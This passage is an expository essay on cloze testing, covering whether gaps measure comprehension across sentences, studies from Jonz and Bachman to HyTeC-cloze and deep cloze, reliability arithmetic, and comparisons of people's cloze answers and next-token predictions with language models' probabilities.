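Readers seem to have restored more than half of the words they would normally have restored in these gaps. If Jonz was right that readers "require" the other sentences, r should be close to zero, and the total score should have fallen by nearly a third. Kibby and Jonz used different passages, so the numbers are only rough. Still, the other sentences seem to be helpful but not essential for many of these gaps, much as one would expect from McKenna's account of redundant clues.

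Jonz's finding that tests are consistent also has a limit, because two tests can have the same proportion of nouns, pronouns and prepositions and still not be equally hard. Kleijn reviews several studies in which moving the starting point of the deletions barely changed the mix of word types, as expected when a sample is long enough to resemble the whole text. But in a 2010 study by O'Toole and King with 556 participants, scores on the same text differed significantly between starting points.

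### A sensitive gap and a total score

If Jonz's estimate is exactly right, a test with 50 gaps has 16 that require information from other sentences and 34 that do not.

| | Gaps that need only their own sentence | Gaps that need other sentences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader | 30 of 34 | 4 of 16 | 34 of 50 |
| Second reader | 22 of 34 | 12 of 16 | 34 of 50 |

The second reader restored three times as many of the words that depend on other sentences, but both readers have the same total score. Sixteen gaps in this test are sensitive to cross-sentence comprehension, yet you can't tell from the total which reader is better at it.

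Real readers who know more grammar and vocabulary usually also follow a text better, so the total score will often rank them correctly. But it would misrank readers whose abilities diverge, such as a learner with excellent grammar who cannot follow a story.

The two sides were often answering different questions. Chihara and colleagues called their 1977 article *Are Cloze Items Sensitive to Constraints across Sentences?*, and the answer is yes if even some items are. Shanahan and colleagues were asking whether the test as a whole measures comprehension across sentences. Markham also judged the test as a whole, concluding that cloze with mechanical deletion is "primarily" a sentence-level task and not an adequate measure of anything wider. If 32 per cent of gaps need other sentences, Markham's "primarily" and Jonz's "high level of sensitivity" are both fair descriptions of the same test.

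Later summaries made the disagreement look sharper than this. Brown divides researchers into those who thought cloze works mainly within clauses and sentences and those who thought it works predominantly between them, and puts Chihara and colleagues in the second group. Their experiment doesn't support that strong a claim, since a drop in scores can't show that most gaps depend on other sentences. *What Makes a Cloze Item Difficult?* calls it "absurd" to think that cloze measures only what lies between sentences, and unlikely that it measures only what lies within a clause. The paper suggests that the truth lies between the two positions or in some combination of them. A combination seems the better description, because different gaps require different things and a total score adds the results together.

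There is a real disagreement left over, about whether a fixed-ratio test has enough sensitive gaps to be useful for measuring comprehension across sentences. A tester could score those gaps separately, which would distinguish the two readers in the table. The cost is reliability. Shortening a test to a fraction k of its length changes its reliability from r to

k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

provided that the remaining gaps are as good as those removed. Chihara's tests had reliabilities between 0.84 and 0.93. Starting from 0.85 with 50 gaps, a score based on only 16 of them would have a reliability of about 0.64, which is too low for decisions about individual students. To get back to 0.85, the tester would need 50 gaps that depend on other sentences. At Jonz's rate, a fixed-ratio test would need about 156 gaps to include that many, or nearly 1,100 words of text with every seventh word missing. Choosing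 the gaps deliberately would take far less text, if the tester could tell in advance which ones to choose.

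## Which gaps need the whole passage

Lyle Bachman tried to show testers how to make that choice. In two studies, from 1982 and 1985, Bachman sorted gaps by the information a reader needs to fill them, which shifted the debate from the cloze test as a method to individual gaps. Alderson and Jonz disagreed about how many gaps require information from outside the sentence. But according to *Investigating the construct measured by banked gap-fill items*, all three thought that what a gap measures depends closely on the missing word. If they were right, there is no general answer to whether cloze tests measure comprehension.

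### Bachman's levels

*Clozing in on readability* (Kleijn, 2018) lists four levels in the 1985 scheme. At the first level, a reader can restore the word from its own clause, as with "up" in the vase passage. The second level requires another clause of the same sentence, as with the missing "it" in "Ana washed the vase and then dropped ___". The third requires a different sentence, as with "vase" in the vase passage. The fourth requires knowledge from outside the text, as with "The Titanic sank in ___", unless the text gives the year somewhere else.

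McKamey reports that Bachman compared the difficulty of gaps at different levels and concluded that a tester who chooses the gaps can aim a test at sentences or at the whole text. For the 1985 study, Bachman made two tests from one passage. One used fixed-ratio deletion. For the other, Bachman chose as many gaps as possible that needed information from another clause or sentence. Chapelle and Abraham (1990) report in *Cloze method* that the second test was easier but that the two otherwise gave similar results. Both had a reliability of 0.86. Correlations with six other language tests ranged from 0.62 to 0.82 for the chosen gaps and from 0.68 to 0.81 for the fixed-ratio ones.

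These figures give little support to the idea that choosing the gaps changes what a test measures. Perhaps learners who follow a text well also tend to know more grammar, so both tests would rank them similarly whatever the gaps required. Or perhaps many of the chosen gaps could be filled without the information Bachman had in mind.

The second possibility is hard to exclude because Bachman was the only judge. In half of the cases where Jonz later disagreed with Bachman's classification, Jonz thought the missing word belonged to a fixed phrase that a reader could complete without the rest of the text. Experts also find it difficult to imagine meeting the gap as a new reader would, because they have read the whole passage and know the answer.

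### Readers thinking aloud

In 1996, Sasaki gave eight learners of English a 294-word passage with every sixth word missing and recorded them thinking aloud as they filled the gaps. Sasaki then used a modified version of Bachman's levels to classify each gap by the information the learners reported using. Most of the gaps required information from the clause containing the gap.

Yamashita (2003), in *Processes of taking a gap-filling test*, had twelve Japanese students, six skilled readers and six less skilled, think aloud and got the opposite result from Sasaki. Both groups used information from across the text more often than any other kind, and the skilled readers did so more. The test's 16 gaps were chosen to require this kind of information, which McKamey thinks probably explains the difference. That is the natural explanation, but the two studies also used different passages and students,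 and had only twenty participants in total.

*Investigating the construct measured by banked gap-fill items* reviews more studies in which other features of the task mattered. Storey (1997) found that gaps at discourse markers, such as "however", made students look across sentences, while gaps at other cohesive words led them to read nearby text. Gao and Gu (2008) gave 18 learners a list of words to choose from. The learners relied mostly on the clause around each gap, and many said it was faster to look for a word of the right part of speech. The paper's own experiment tracked the eye movements of 28 people on 24 gaps that also came with a word list. Those with lower scores put more effort into local reading, so people can read differently to fill the same gap.

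Thinking aloud has two weaknesses as evidence of what a gap requires. Yamashita noticed that students had nothing to report when an answer came automatically. Grammatical gaps presumably produce automatic answers most often, so the method may exaggerate the role of the wider text. Thinking aloud also records what readers used, which can be more than they needed. A reader may mention the sentence about Ana even when the next three words would have been enough to fill the gap.

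### The least context that is enough

Trace (2016), in *A Validation Argument for Cloze Test Item Function in Second Language Assessment*, used an experiment instead of expert judgement and readers' reports, and published the results in *Clozing the gap* (2020). The gaps came from cloze tests that Brown had made by removing every twelfth word from 50 library passages. Trace kept the 23 tests that worked best, with reliabilities of at least 0.80, and randomly picked 15, which contained 449 gaps.

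The study used three sets of answers. Two came from cloze tests taken by 675 native English speakers and by 2,246 university students learning English in Russia and Japan. For the third, Trace paid native speakers, recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk website, to complete sentences while seeing different amounts of the surrounding text. Trace looked for the least context they needed to consistently supply the author's word.

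| What the gap required | Gaps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Only its own sentence | 100 | 22% |
| Other sentences | 72 | 16% |
| Knowledge from outside the text, or no single answer | 277 | 62% |

Trace describes the first two kinds as present in relatively equal numbers, which slightly overstates the balance. Still, 72 gaps, or about five in each 30-gap test, are enough to refute the claim that a fixed-ratio test never requires context from beyond the sentence.

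The last row is the largest, partly because of the scoring. Trace credited only the author's own word, so if a gap had several good answers, people might never agree on the original one, however much text they saw. Some of these gaps may well depend on other sentences. For example, readers who know about the vase might split between "vase" and "ornament". The share of gaps that need other sentences could therefore be anywhere from 16 to 78 per cent (every row except the first). Jonz's estimate of 32 per cent is inside that range, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes it.

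Trace's later study of the same gaps gives their difficulty for the learners, on a scale where the chance of a right answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

with a for the learner's ability and d for the gap's difficulty. After Trace removed gaps that fitted the model badly or were otherwise unusual, the average difficulty was 0.11 for gaps that needed only their own sentence, 0.54 for gaps that needed others, and 2.19 for the rest. A learner with an even chance on an average gap of the first kind would have a 39 per cent chance on one that needed other sentences and an 11 per cent chance on one of the remaining gaps.

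The difference between 0.11 and 0.54 was not significant. But the margin of error is about half a point either way, so gaps that need other sentences could still be nearly a full point harder, which would lower the 39 per cent to about 27.

Results for the gaps were very similar for native speakers and learners, and Trace concluded that the gaps measure the same thing in both groups. That conclusion goes a little too far, because two groups can find the same gaps hard for different reasons. Yamashita's skilled and less skilled readers, for example, used different information on the same test. The experiment does establish how much text native speakers need to fill a given gap, so experts don't have to guess.

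### A procedure for excluding local gaps

Suzanne Kleijn, Henk Pander Maat and Ted Sanders wanted a test that any tester could make from almost any text. Their Hybrid Text Comprehension cloze, or HyTeC-cloze, combines rational and fixed-ratio deletion. Kleijn's dissertation gives the steps:

1. The tester leaves the title and first sentence whole, then rules out words that readers could restore from grammar or habit. These include articles, prepositions, auxiliary verbs, "and", and parts of set phrases like "once upon a time". Pronouns that refer back and most conjunctions remain, because they often connect sentences.
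2. The tester rules out words that readers could only guess, such as numbers, units and compass directions. A name or technical term is also ruled out the first time it appears, but not after that.
3. One word in ten becomes a gap, so a text of 300 words needs 30. If 120 candidates remain, the tester deals them out in turn into four versions of the test and picks two versions at random.
4. The tester makes sure that no two gaps are next to each other and that no repeated word fills more than its share of them.
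5. Two judges decide which answers are acceptable, and a third settles disagreements.

The selection rules are easy to apply consistently. A student assistant new to cloze tests applied them to three texts and agreed with the researchers on about 96 per cent of the words. This largely removes the problem that Jonz had with Bachman's judgements, but it doesn't show that the rules pick the right gaps.

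Kleijn tried the procedure on 2,926 Dutch secondary school students, most of whom took four tests each. With acceptable-word scoring, reliability averaged 0.83 and never fell below 0.70. Scores correlated 0.61 on average with a standard reading test and 0.60 with a vocabulary test. Established reading tests correlate between 0.31 and 0.79 with one another, so 0.61 is respectable. The journal version, *Cloze testing for comprehension assessment* (2019), concludes that the HyTeC-cloze matches standardised reading tests and sometimes outperforms them.

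The new test correlates as well with vocabulary as with reading, which is a reason for caution. Early cloze tests had the same problem, because they correlated with tests of many other abilities. Kleijn points out that the reading and vocabulary tests also correlated at 0.57 with each other. That explains why the new test's two correlations are similar, but it doesn't show which ability the test measures.

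Kleijn has better evidence that filling the gaps doesn't depend on the words immediately around them. A computer model estimated the probability of each missing word from the two words before it and from the two words after it. Together these estimates explained only 2.4 per cent of the variation in whether students filled a gap acceptably, and 7.3 per cent when only the original word counted as correct.

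However, four words are much less than a sentence, and a word that is unpredictable from its nearest neighbours may still be obvious from the rest of its sentence. The procedure had also already removed the most predictable words. This left less variation in predictability, so predictability could explain less.

In the second sentence of the vase passage, "Her father swept up the pieces and asked who had broken the vase", the procedure leaves six candidate gaps: "her", "father", "pieces", "asked", "broken" and "vase". The rules exclude "swept up" as a phrasal verb, along with "the", "and", "who" and "had". A reader could restore "pieces", "asked" and "broken" from the rest of the sentence, and might guess "father", or an acceptable substitute like "mother", without knowing anything about Ana. Only "her" and "vase" clearly depend on the first sentence. The procedure therefore raises the share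 of useful gaps, but a good score on all six would still depend mostly on information within a single sentence.

### Gaps that depend on the situation

In *Cloze tests may be quick, but are they dirty?*, the Danish researchers Gellert and Elbro (2013) instead designed gaps that readers could fill only by inferring how ideas connect. In one example, a passage warns that skin may become dry on a flight, and the next sentence advises bringing ___ on longer flights. The choices are water, ear plugs, medicine and cream. All four are sensible things to take on a plane, so the reader has to use the earlier sentence to choose cream.

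In a study of 204 adults, scores on this ten-minute test correlated 0.84 with scores on a 30-minute test of comprehension questions. Early researchers found a correlation almost as high, 0.80, with ordinary cloze tests, so the better argument for the new test is that vocabulary and decoding (turning written letters into words) accounted for only a small part of its correlation with comprehension.

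The deep cloze test in Jensen and Elbro's *Clozing in on reading comprehension* (2022) requires an inference about the whole situation. In one passage, a woman is in a hurry. Her bag is in the car, and her ticket, keys and wallet are in her pocket. Her husband runs after her with her ___, which is lucky, because otherwise she would not have got very far. The choices are passport, packed lunch, shopping list and USB key. The passage doesn't mention that she is going abroad, so the reader has to infer it, building what Kintsch calls a situation model, and then work out which missing item would stop her.

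Jensen and Elbro gave the deep cloze test to 83 adult students, along with a conventional comprehension test and tests of vocabulary, decoding and sentence-level cloze. The deep cloze test explained differences in comprehension beyond what the vocabulary, decoding and sentence-level cloze tests could explain. It also accounted for all of the overlap between the comprehension test and a task in which students identified what a text was about.

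The comparison with sentence-level cloze is the most useful part of this study. Both tests involve filling gaps, so general skill at filling gaps can't easily explain why the deep cloze test added something. But no short test measures sentence-level skill perfectly, so the deep cloze test may only have picked up sentence-level skill that the other test missed. A bigger sample and several sentence-level tests would help to rule this out.

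A reader might also choose "passport" because it often appears near "ticket", without imagining the journey. People probably do both. Changing the woman's destination to the opera, while keeping the ticket, would help separate the two. The change should make a reader less sure of "passport" only if they picture the situation rather than rely on the association with "ticket".

University teachers have tried a similar approach with harder texts. In *Testing reading comprehension of theoretical discourse with cloze*, Greene (2001) placed gaps in economics texts so that students had to recognise links in the argument and draw inferences from other sentences. Scores had about the same average, spread and distribution as scores on true–false tests of the same kind of reasoning. The similarity, which Greene took as support for the design, is weak evidence because two tests can produce identical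 distributions even if the students who do best on one do worst on the other.

### The cost of choosing

Taylor wanted the gaps to sample the whole text, but they no longer do so when a tester chooses them. If every twelfth word is missing, a score of 60 per cent estimates how well readers could restore the words of that text in general, but it does not if the tester picked the gaps for their difficulty. A tester could make a simple story look demanding by picking its three hardest words. Alderson warned, in a passage Kleijn quotes, that a selection can give "a false impression of the nature of a text".

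The HyTeC-cloze keeps part of the old advantage because the tester decides which words are eligible but not which of them become gaps. It samples a text's content words and connections but leaves out most of its grammar, so it is suitable for comparing texts, which was Kleijn's purpose. The deep cloze test, which has one gap in each short passage, is better suited to comparing readers.

Both designs also depend on a theory of comprehension. The HyTeC-cloze treats comprehension as roughly what is left after removing grammar, habit and guesswork, while the deep cloze test treats it as the construction of a situation model. If the theory is wrong, the test will consistently measure the wrong thing. *Investigating the construct measured by banked gap-fill items* reports Yamashita's warning that even carefully chosen words may not test what the tester intended. Some of Yamashita's students filled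 gaps using nearby grammar or prior knowledge.

It would also be hard to find enough gaps that need the whole passage. A reliable score needs 50, and Trace's experiment could confirm five per test. At that rate, a tester would have to search more than ten passages of 350 to 500 words.

### With and without the other sentences

A theory can suggest where to put a gap, and the tester can then check whether readers need the whole passage to fill it. One group of readers sees only the sentence with the gap, and a similar group sees the whole passage. Each group may mostly succeed or mostly fail, so there are four possible outcomes.

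| | Most readers succeed with the whole passage | Most readers fail with the whole passage |
|---|---|---|
| Most succeed with the sentence alone | "up": the sentence is enough | Rare: the other sentences must be misleading |
| Most fail with the sentence alone | "vase": readers need the other sentences | The year the Titanic sank, if few readers know it |

A gap is evidence of comprehension across sentences only if readers fail it without the other sentences and pass it with them, which is the bottom-left outcome. This rule applies to any gap, regardless of who chose it or why. LAMBADA, a set of gaps for testing language models, uses a similar rule.

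Readers rarely all fail or all succeed, so it helps to put the rule in numbers. Let p be the share who restore the word with the whole passage and q the share who restore it from the sentence alone. If nobody who could manage with the sentence is put off by seeing the rest, the share of right answers that required the other sentences is

(p − q) / p

If 90 per cent of readers fill a gap correctly with the passage and 5 per cent do so without it, about 94 per cent of the correct answers depend on the passage. A correct answer is then strong evidence that the reader used the other sentences. If the figures are 60 and 30 per cent, half of the readers who got the word right would have done so without the passage. Kibby found only small losses when sentences were isolated, which suggests that many gaps in ordinary cloze tests are like this second example. Such gaps contribute to a difference between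 groups but provide little evidence about any one reader.

When gaps are multiple-choice, guessing sets a minimum for q. If readers see only "Her husband ran after her with her ___" and four choices, about a quarter of them should pick the right word by chance. If half of them choose "passport", the word is too easy to guess and the tester needs better alternatives.

A tester needs few readers to show that a gap depends on the whole passage when the effect is large. If 27 out of 30 readers restore a word when they see the passage, and 3 out of another 30 restore it when they see only its sentence, there is no real doubt that the other sentences matter. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference between 60 and 45 per cent, a tester would need about 170 readers in each group. But a tester looking for good gaps can discard the doubtful ones.

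The result holds only for readers like those who took part. Children who know a lot about soccer may fill a gap in a match report from its own sentence, while other children need the earlier paragraphs. The native speakers in Trace's study had enough grammar to use every clue in the sentence containing the gap, so where they needed only that sentence, a learner might need the rest of the passage.

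Passing the rule is also not enough to show understanding, since a reader can still get "vase" by repeating a noun. A tester can make this harder by changing the earlier text while keeping the sentence with the gap the same. Suppose one version begins "Ana put the vase on the shelf and dropped the jug", and in another she puts down the jug and drops the vase. The right answer changes but the two objects don't, so someone who picks any breakable noun will be right about half the time. Repeating the last noun would still work in both versions, so the tester should also vary the order, as in "Ana dropped the jug after putting the vase on the shelf". A reader who gets all of these right has at least kept track of which object fell.

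## Whether a score means the same for a person and a model

Testing a cloze gap on people shows what people need to fill it. A language model has read far more than any person and learned in a different way, so it may need something else. Language testers faced a milder version of this problem long before language models existed, when they gave the same cloze tests to native speakers and foreign learners and wanted to compare the results.

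### How closely cloze scores follow comprehension

Early results for native speakers were encouraging. McKamey lists studies from the 1950s and 1960s in which cloze scores correlated with reading comprehension at between 0.54 and 0.95. John Bormuth, a reading researcher at the University of Chicago, found correlations of 0.95 and 0.96 with other measures of readability. These were probably so high partly because readability is a property of passages, and a passage's average score over many readers depends much less on luck than one reader's score does. But later studies found that cloze scores also correlate well with almost every other kind of language test.

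*Cloze Test Performance and Cognitive Abilities*, a meta-analysis covering 110 years of research, extends this finding beyond language. It combines 634 correlations from 89 studies with 37,912 participants. On average, cloze scores correlated at 0.61 with general intelligence, 0.54 with crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge and skill, such as vocabulary), and 0.48 with fluid intelligence (the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems).

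A correlation of 0.54 means that the two sets of scores share 29 per cent of their variation. The real connection is probably closer, because measurement error pulls correlations down and the meta-analysis did not correct for it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one test × reliability of the other)

Brown's 50 library passages had an average reliability of 0.70. If the other tests had a reliability of 0.80, an observed correlation of 0.54 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.72, and an observed correlation of 0.48 corresponds to a true correlation of 0.64.

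These figures don't show which ability a cloze test measures. The 95 per cent intervals for the links with crystallized intelligence (0.49 to 0.59) and fluid intelligence (0.42 to 0.54) overlap, and the link with reading comprehension was about as strong as the link with other crystallized abilities. The deletion pattern made no significant difference either. That is some evidence against Bachman's hope that testers can target particular abilities by choosing which words to delete, but testers have chosen gaps for so many purposes that an average across them may hide real differences.

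Ackerman, Beier and Bowen (2000), in *Explorations of crystallized intelligence*, found that among 167 adults aged 18 to 69, scores on cloze and completion tests helped account for how much people knew about subjects such as biology and US history. Since combining sentences well doesn't by itself teach anyone biology, the link probably arises because people who read a lot both know more and fill gaps better, though a correlation can't distinguish this from a direct connection.

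The meta-analysis suggests treating cloze as a test format, like multiple choice, that testers can use for many abilities. What the test measures would then depend on the gaps, just as it depends on the questions in multiple choice. This fits the evidence on individual gaps and would apply equally to gaps that a researcher sets for a model.

### Abilities that develop together

Shanahan, whose students filled gaps as well in scrambled passages as in intact ones, still thinks cloze and maze tests predict reading comprehension reasonably well. According to Shanahan, the tests measure how well students interpret single sentences, which predicts comprehension because people rarely learn to read sentences without also learning to read texts. Measuring one ability therefore helps predict the other, much as a child's height predicts vocabulary size.

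This explanation can account for surprisingly high correlations. If cloze scores are connected with the comprehension of texts only through the reading of sentences, then

r(cloze, texts) = r(cloze, sentences) × r(sentences, texts)

If both correlations on the right are 0.9, cloze scores would correlate with text comprehension at 0.81, close to the 0.80 that two early studies found. The main evidence for cloze as a reading test could therefore have come from a test in which no gap depended on another sentence.

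Reading sentences and reading texts are correlated skills in people, who learn both at school, over the same years and from the same books. If that correlation were only 0.3 in some other population, the same test would correlate with text comprehension at 0.27.

Even in people, the link between test scores and understanding is weak enough to cause mistakes about individuals. *Reading Comprehension Tests Vary in the Skills They Assess* (Keenan, Betjemann and Olson, 2008) describes a study that used three common reading tests to look for children with poor comprehension. Of the children, 43.5 per cent were picked out by at least one test, but only 9.4 per cent by all three.

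A model can learn to restore words from nearby context without learning to use more distant context. A 5-gram model, for example, predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of word sequences in a large collection of text. It can restore "up" after "swept" in some sentences, but it cannot use anything more than four words back. Anyone who can read sentences can use context from further back than that.

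Researchers could test how closely cloze scores track comprehension in modern models by training two models on the same books, one with the sentences in order and the other with all the sentences shuffled across the whole collection. Both models would see every sentence, but only the first could learn how sentences relate to one another. If the two filled ordinary cloze gaps about equally well but only one could answer questions about a story, a cloze score would not predict comprehension for models in general.

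Developers don't train chatbots on shuffled books, so following ordinary models through training would be more useful. Researchers would save copies of a model at intervals and give each copy two tests, one with gaps that can be filled using only the sentence they appear in, and one with questions that require several sentences. If scores on both tests rose together in models of many designs, Shanahan's explanation would apply to language models too. If the gaps became easy early on and the questions stayed hard for much longer, a high score on an ordinary cloze test would be weak evidence of a model's comprehension. Showing that newer models do better on both tests wouldn't be enough, because newer models do better at almost everything. The comparison of loss and ability across OpenAI's models has the same weakness.

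### One test, several groups

A cloze score can mean different things even when all the test-takers are human. In *A cloze is a cloze is a cloze?* (1984), Brown compared the results of a single cloze test in groups of students with wider and narrower ranges of ability in English. The table shows four of the eight sets of results, which Brown reprinted in 2002. The last column is derived from the others and was not in the original.

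| Results | Spread of scores (standard deviation) | Reliability | Correlation with an outside measure of English | Typical error in a student's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1978a | 12.45 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 2.8 |
| 1981a | 6.71 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 2.8 |
| 1982a | 4.84 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 2.7 |
| 1982d | 3.38 | 0.31 | 0.43 | 2.8 |

Brown remarks that the same test was among the best ever reported and also among the worst. The last column suggests why. The typical error is

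standard deviation × √(1 − reliability)

and it stays between 2.6 and 2.9 points in all eight sets of results. The test placed each student about equally precisely every time. Reliability fell because the students became more alike, so that an error of 2.8 points, which is trivial when scores range over 46 points, was enough to shuffle the order when they ranged over 14.

The same arithmetic applies to models. Across models from the last eight years, which range from those that could barely finish a paragraph to those that prove theorems, almost any two sensible measures of language ability will correlate highly. That correlation is weak evidence of how well one measure predicts the other among this year's leading models, which are much closer in ability. In Brown's study, the test's correlation with an outside measure fell from 0.90 to 0.43 between groups, even though the test was no less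 precise.

In a later study, Brown took the passage on automatic control that Bachman had used in 1985 and made five tests from it, each with 30 gaps, by moving the deletions one or two words left or right. The test takers were 193 Japanese university students who knew little English and 143 secondary school students who knew a lot, most of whom had lived abroad. With exact-word scoring, 67 of the 150 gaps got no correct answers from the weaker group, and 41 got none from the stronger group.

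Brown calls a gap "switched off" when everyone fills it or everyone fails it, because it then cannot separate one student from another. Only 27 gaps separated the better students from the worse ones well in the weaker group, compared with 65 in the stronger group. Depending on the test, the scoring and the group, between 24 and 69 per cent of the gaps that separated students well in one group did not do so in the other. Brown concluded that the two groups had in effect taken substantially different tests.

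Some of these differences may be luck, since only about 30 or 40 students tried each gap, and a gap can easily fall above a cut-off in one group and below it in another. But gaps that nobody restored can't be used to tell students apart, whatever the reason, and the weaker group had many more of them.

The other traits that a cloze score reflects can also differ between groups. Chapelle and Abraham review attempts to link cloze scores to a test of finding a simple shape hidden in a complicated drawing. In Chapelle's 1988 study, learners' scores on that test did not correlate with their cloze scores, but for native speakers in ordinary first-year university courses who took the same cloze test, the correlation was 0.63 after correction for measurement error. The group of native speakers was small, and McKamey's learners also showed no link between cloze and incomplete pictures, so the result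 for native speakers needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

Keenan and colleagues gave several reading tests to 510 children and teenagers aged 8 to 18. In one, they read short passages silently and supplied a missing word. Their scores on this test depended more on decoding than on comprehension. Listening comprehension accounted for only 7 per cent of the variation independently of decoding, though the balance between the two skills changed considerably with age and word-reading skill. A language model receives text as tokens and never has to work out a word from its letters as a child does. Decoding, the skill that most affects children's scores on this test, therefore could not explain differences between models' scores.

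Easy gaps don't separate strong language models. If every model in a comparison restores "up" after "swept", that gap contributes nothing to the differences between their scores. This could make an ordinary cloze test a better measure of cross-sentence comprehension for models than for people. Suppose Jonz's estimate is right and 16 of 50 gaps require information from other sentences. If all the models restore the other 34, every difference in their scores comes from those 16. But the gaps that still separate the models could just as well be those that have no single right answer or depend on a rare fact, which Trace put at 62 per cent of the total. The test would then mostly rank models by knowledge and luck.

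One way to check is to compare which gaps are hard for people and for models. In Trace's study, largely the same gaps were hard for native speakers and learners. If a model failed gaps that nearly all readers fill and filled gaps that most readers miss, its abilities would be very different from theirs even if the total scores were equal. Finding the same gaps hard would be weaker evidence that the abilities are alike, as it was for Trace's two groups.

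### What people write and what models expect

Researchers have compared people's answers with models' probabilities on 3,085 sentences, nearly all seven to ten words long. At least 100 people filled in the missing word in each sentence. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ___", their most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp".

Jacobs, Grobol and Tsang (2024), in *Large-scale cloze evaluation*, tested several models, including members of Pythia, a family of research models trained on the same text in different sizes. A small Pythia model gave people's most common answer the highest probability in only 28 per cent of cases. Most models gave people's answers far too little probability. When the researchers compared how models and people ranked only the words people had supplied, the correlation stayed below 0.5 even for the largest models they tried. They concluded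 that a model's output cannot replace or explain people's cloze answers.

Two of the researchers, Jacobs and Grobol (2026), returned to the same sentences two years later in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction* and found that larger models match people better. They also compared the models with a 5-gram model, which predicts each word from the four before it. The word rankings of a Pythia model with 70 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) had a correlation of 0.57 with the 5-gram scores, compared with 0.44 for a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and about 0.18 for people's answers. So the larger model depended less on short sequences of words, and in this respect was closer to people.

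That counts against the view that better prediction is only better knowledge of which words follow which. But it doesn't test how models combine sentences, because every item in the set is a single short sentence. The largest Pythia model in the study is also far smaller than the models behind today's chatbots, so the trend may not hold for them. Even within Pythia, the match with people declined slightly late in training, when more training would normally still improve a model's predictions of text.

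Even the largest model gave a probability of only about 0.25 to a word that three in four people supplied. Jacobs and Grobol describe this as poor calibration, but they are comparing the model with people's answers. A model is trained to predict what writers wrote, which can differ a great deal from those answers. Suppose every reader thinks "hive" has a 40 per cent chance of coming next, "swarm" 35 per cent and "nest" 25 per cent. If each reader writes down the most likely word, they all write "hive" and its cloze probability is 1. A model with exactly the readers' expectations would then appear to underestimate "hive" badly.

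People were also told to finish the sentence with one word, while a model only predicts what comes next. GPT-2's five most likely words after "encountering a" therefore included "black" and "bad", which don't finish the sentence. This difference explains some of the missing probability but apparently not all of it. When Jacobs and Grobol counted only words that people had given, the largest Pythia model still mostly underestimated people's answers.

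The largest model ranked "colony" among its top five words, and a colony is a sensible thing for someone who hates bees to fear. A model can have understood the sentence even if the word it ranks as most likely differs from the one people choose. Matching people's answers perfectly wouldn't prove understanding either, since the model might only have learned their habits.

Reading times allow a different comparison because they are measured as people read, without requiring them to produce a word. People read predictable words faster. They should spend less time on "glasses" after "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear" than after "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear". These sentences come from an experiment with 216 such sets, in which people supplied the target word about 91 per cent of the time in the most predictable version and about 1 per cent in the least predictable. Several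 studies have found that a model's probabilities predict reading times better than cloze probabilities do, and some researchers have proposed giving up the cloze task for this purpose.

Nair and Oh (2026), in a paper also called *Clozing the gap*, asked why the models do better. They used GPT-2 and six measures of reading time from existing experiments. On the four eye-tracking measures, GPT-2's probabilities improved predictions beyond what cloze probabilities achieved, and adding cloze probabilities to GPT-2's did not help. On the other two, for which readers pressed a key to see each word, neither set of probabilities had a clear advantage.

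They then handicapped GPT-2 in three separate tests. In the first, they drew only as many words from it as there had been people in the cloze experiment, and used each word's share of the draws as its probability. In the second, they pooled the probabilities of words with similar meanings, so that "couch" and "sofa" might count as one. In the third, they let it predict only fairly common words. Each change made GPT-2 significantly worse at predicting reading times, and with the first, it no longer did better than the cloze answers.

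In a cloze test with 40 people, the smallest score a word can get above zero is 2.5 per cent. A word with a true probability of 1 in 100 and a word with a true probability of 1 in a million will usually both score zero, although the first is 10,000 times more likely. GPT-2 gives them different probabilities, so it can predict different reading times for them. At least part of the model's advantage therefore comes from its finer scale, which a cloze test with many more participants would also have. Nair and Oh warn that models' probabilities may fit reading times for reasons unrelated to how people predict.

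Jacobs and Grobol point out that larger models match people's cloze answers better but, according to earlier studies, predict reading times worse. They suggest that people may draw more on meaning and distant context when they have to produce a word than when they read one. If so, a model can become more like people in one task and less like them in another, so a single scale can't measure how closely it resembles them.

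### Better predictors than people

Until 2022, nobody had properly compared people and modern models at predicting ordinary web text. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested sixty people on a website where they played Shannon's game, guessing the next token instead of the next letter in random passages from web pages. They made 18,530 guesses and got 29 per cent right. On the same collection of text, GPT-3 got 56 per cent. GPT-Neo-125M, which has less than a thousandth as many parameters as GPT-3, beat every player.

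Practice didn't seem to help. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was still between 26 and 32 per cent. Unfamiliar tokens were part of the difficulty, because the gap between people and models narrowed considerably when the researchers counted only whole-word tokens. They couldn't tell how much of the narrowing came from the tokens themselves and how much from leaving out things like rare names, which models know better than people do.

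Models train to give good probabilities and not just a good first guess, so the researchers also tried to estimate people's perplexity. Nobody can assign probabilities to 50,000 tokens, but people can compare two. If h(x) is the probability a person gives to token x, and y is the token that actually came next, then

h(y) = 1 / Σₓ [h(x) / h(y)]

because the probabilities h(x) add up to 1. The researchers therefore showed 54 people pairs of tokens, one real and one generated by GPT-2, and asked how likely each was to be the real one. Using GPT-2 to choose plausible alternatives meant that they needed only about ten comparisons for each of 120 passages, instead of 50,000.

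People also did worse than the smallest version of GPT-2 in this experiment, but the result is weaker evidence than that from the guessing game. Players could choose only from 11 values between 1 and 99 per cent, and some found the scoring hard to understand. The researchers acknowledge that the result partly reflects how bad people are at expressing confidence in numbers.

Both experiments favour a reader with a large memory. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects for this reason to treating the result as a fair contest, and adds that a model could win and still be poor at planning. A person can understand a news report about a town council without being able to guess the mayor's surname, but a model that has seen the name in other reports can predict it and so gets a lower loss.

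Shlegeris and colleagues give another reason. People write more coherently than GPT-2 but are worse at predicting the next word. Their explanation is that a writer needs to find only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all of them and account for features that don't affect whether the text makes sense, such as whether this writer prefers "large" or "big".

Results from schools show that people can understand a text well even when they predict its words poorly. *Clozing the Readability Gap* (Carlson, 1977) reports how Bormuth matched pupils' cloze scores to their scores on comprehension questions.

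| Words restored | Comprehension questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| 44 to 45 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 52 to 57 per cent | 90 per cent |

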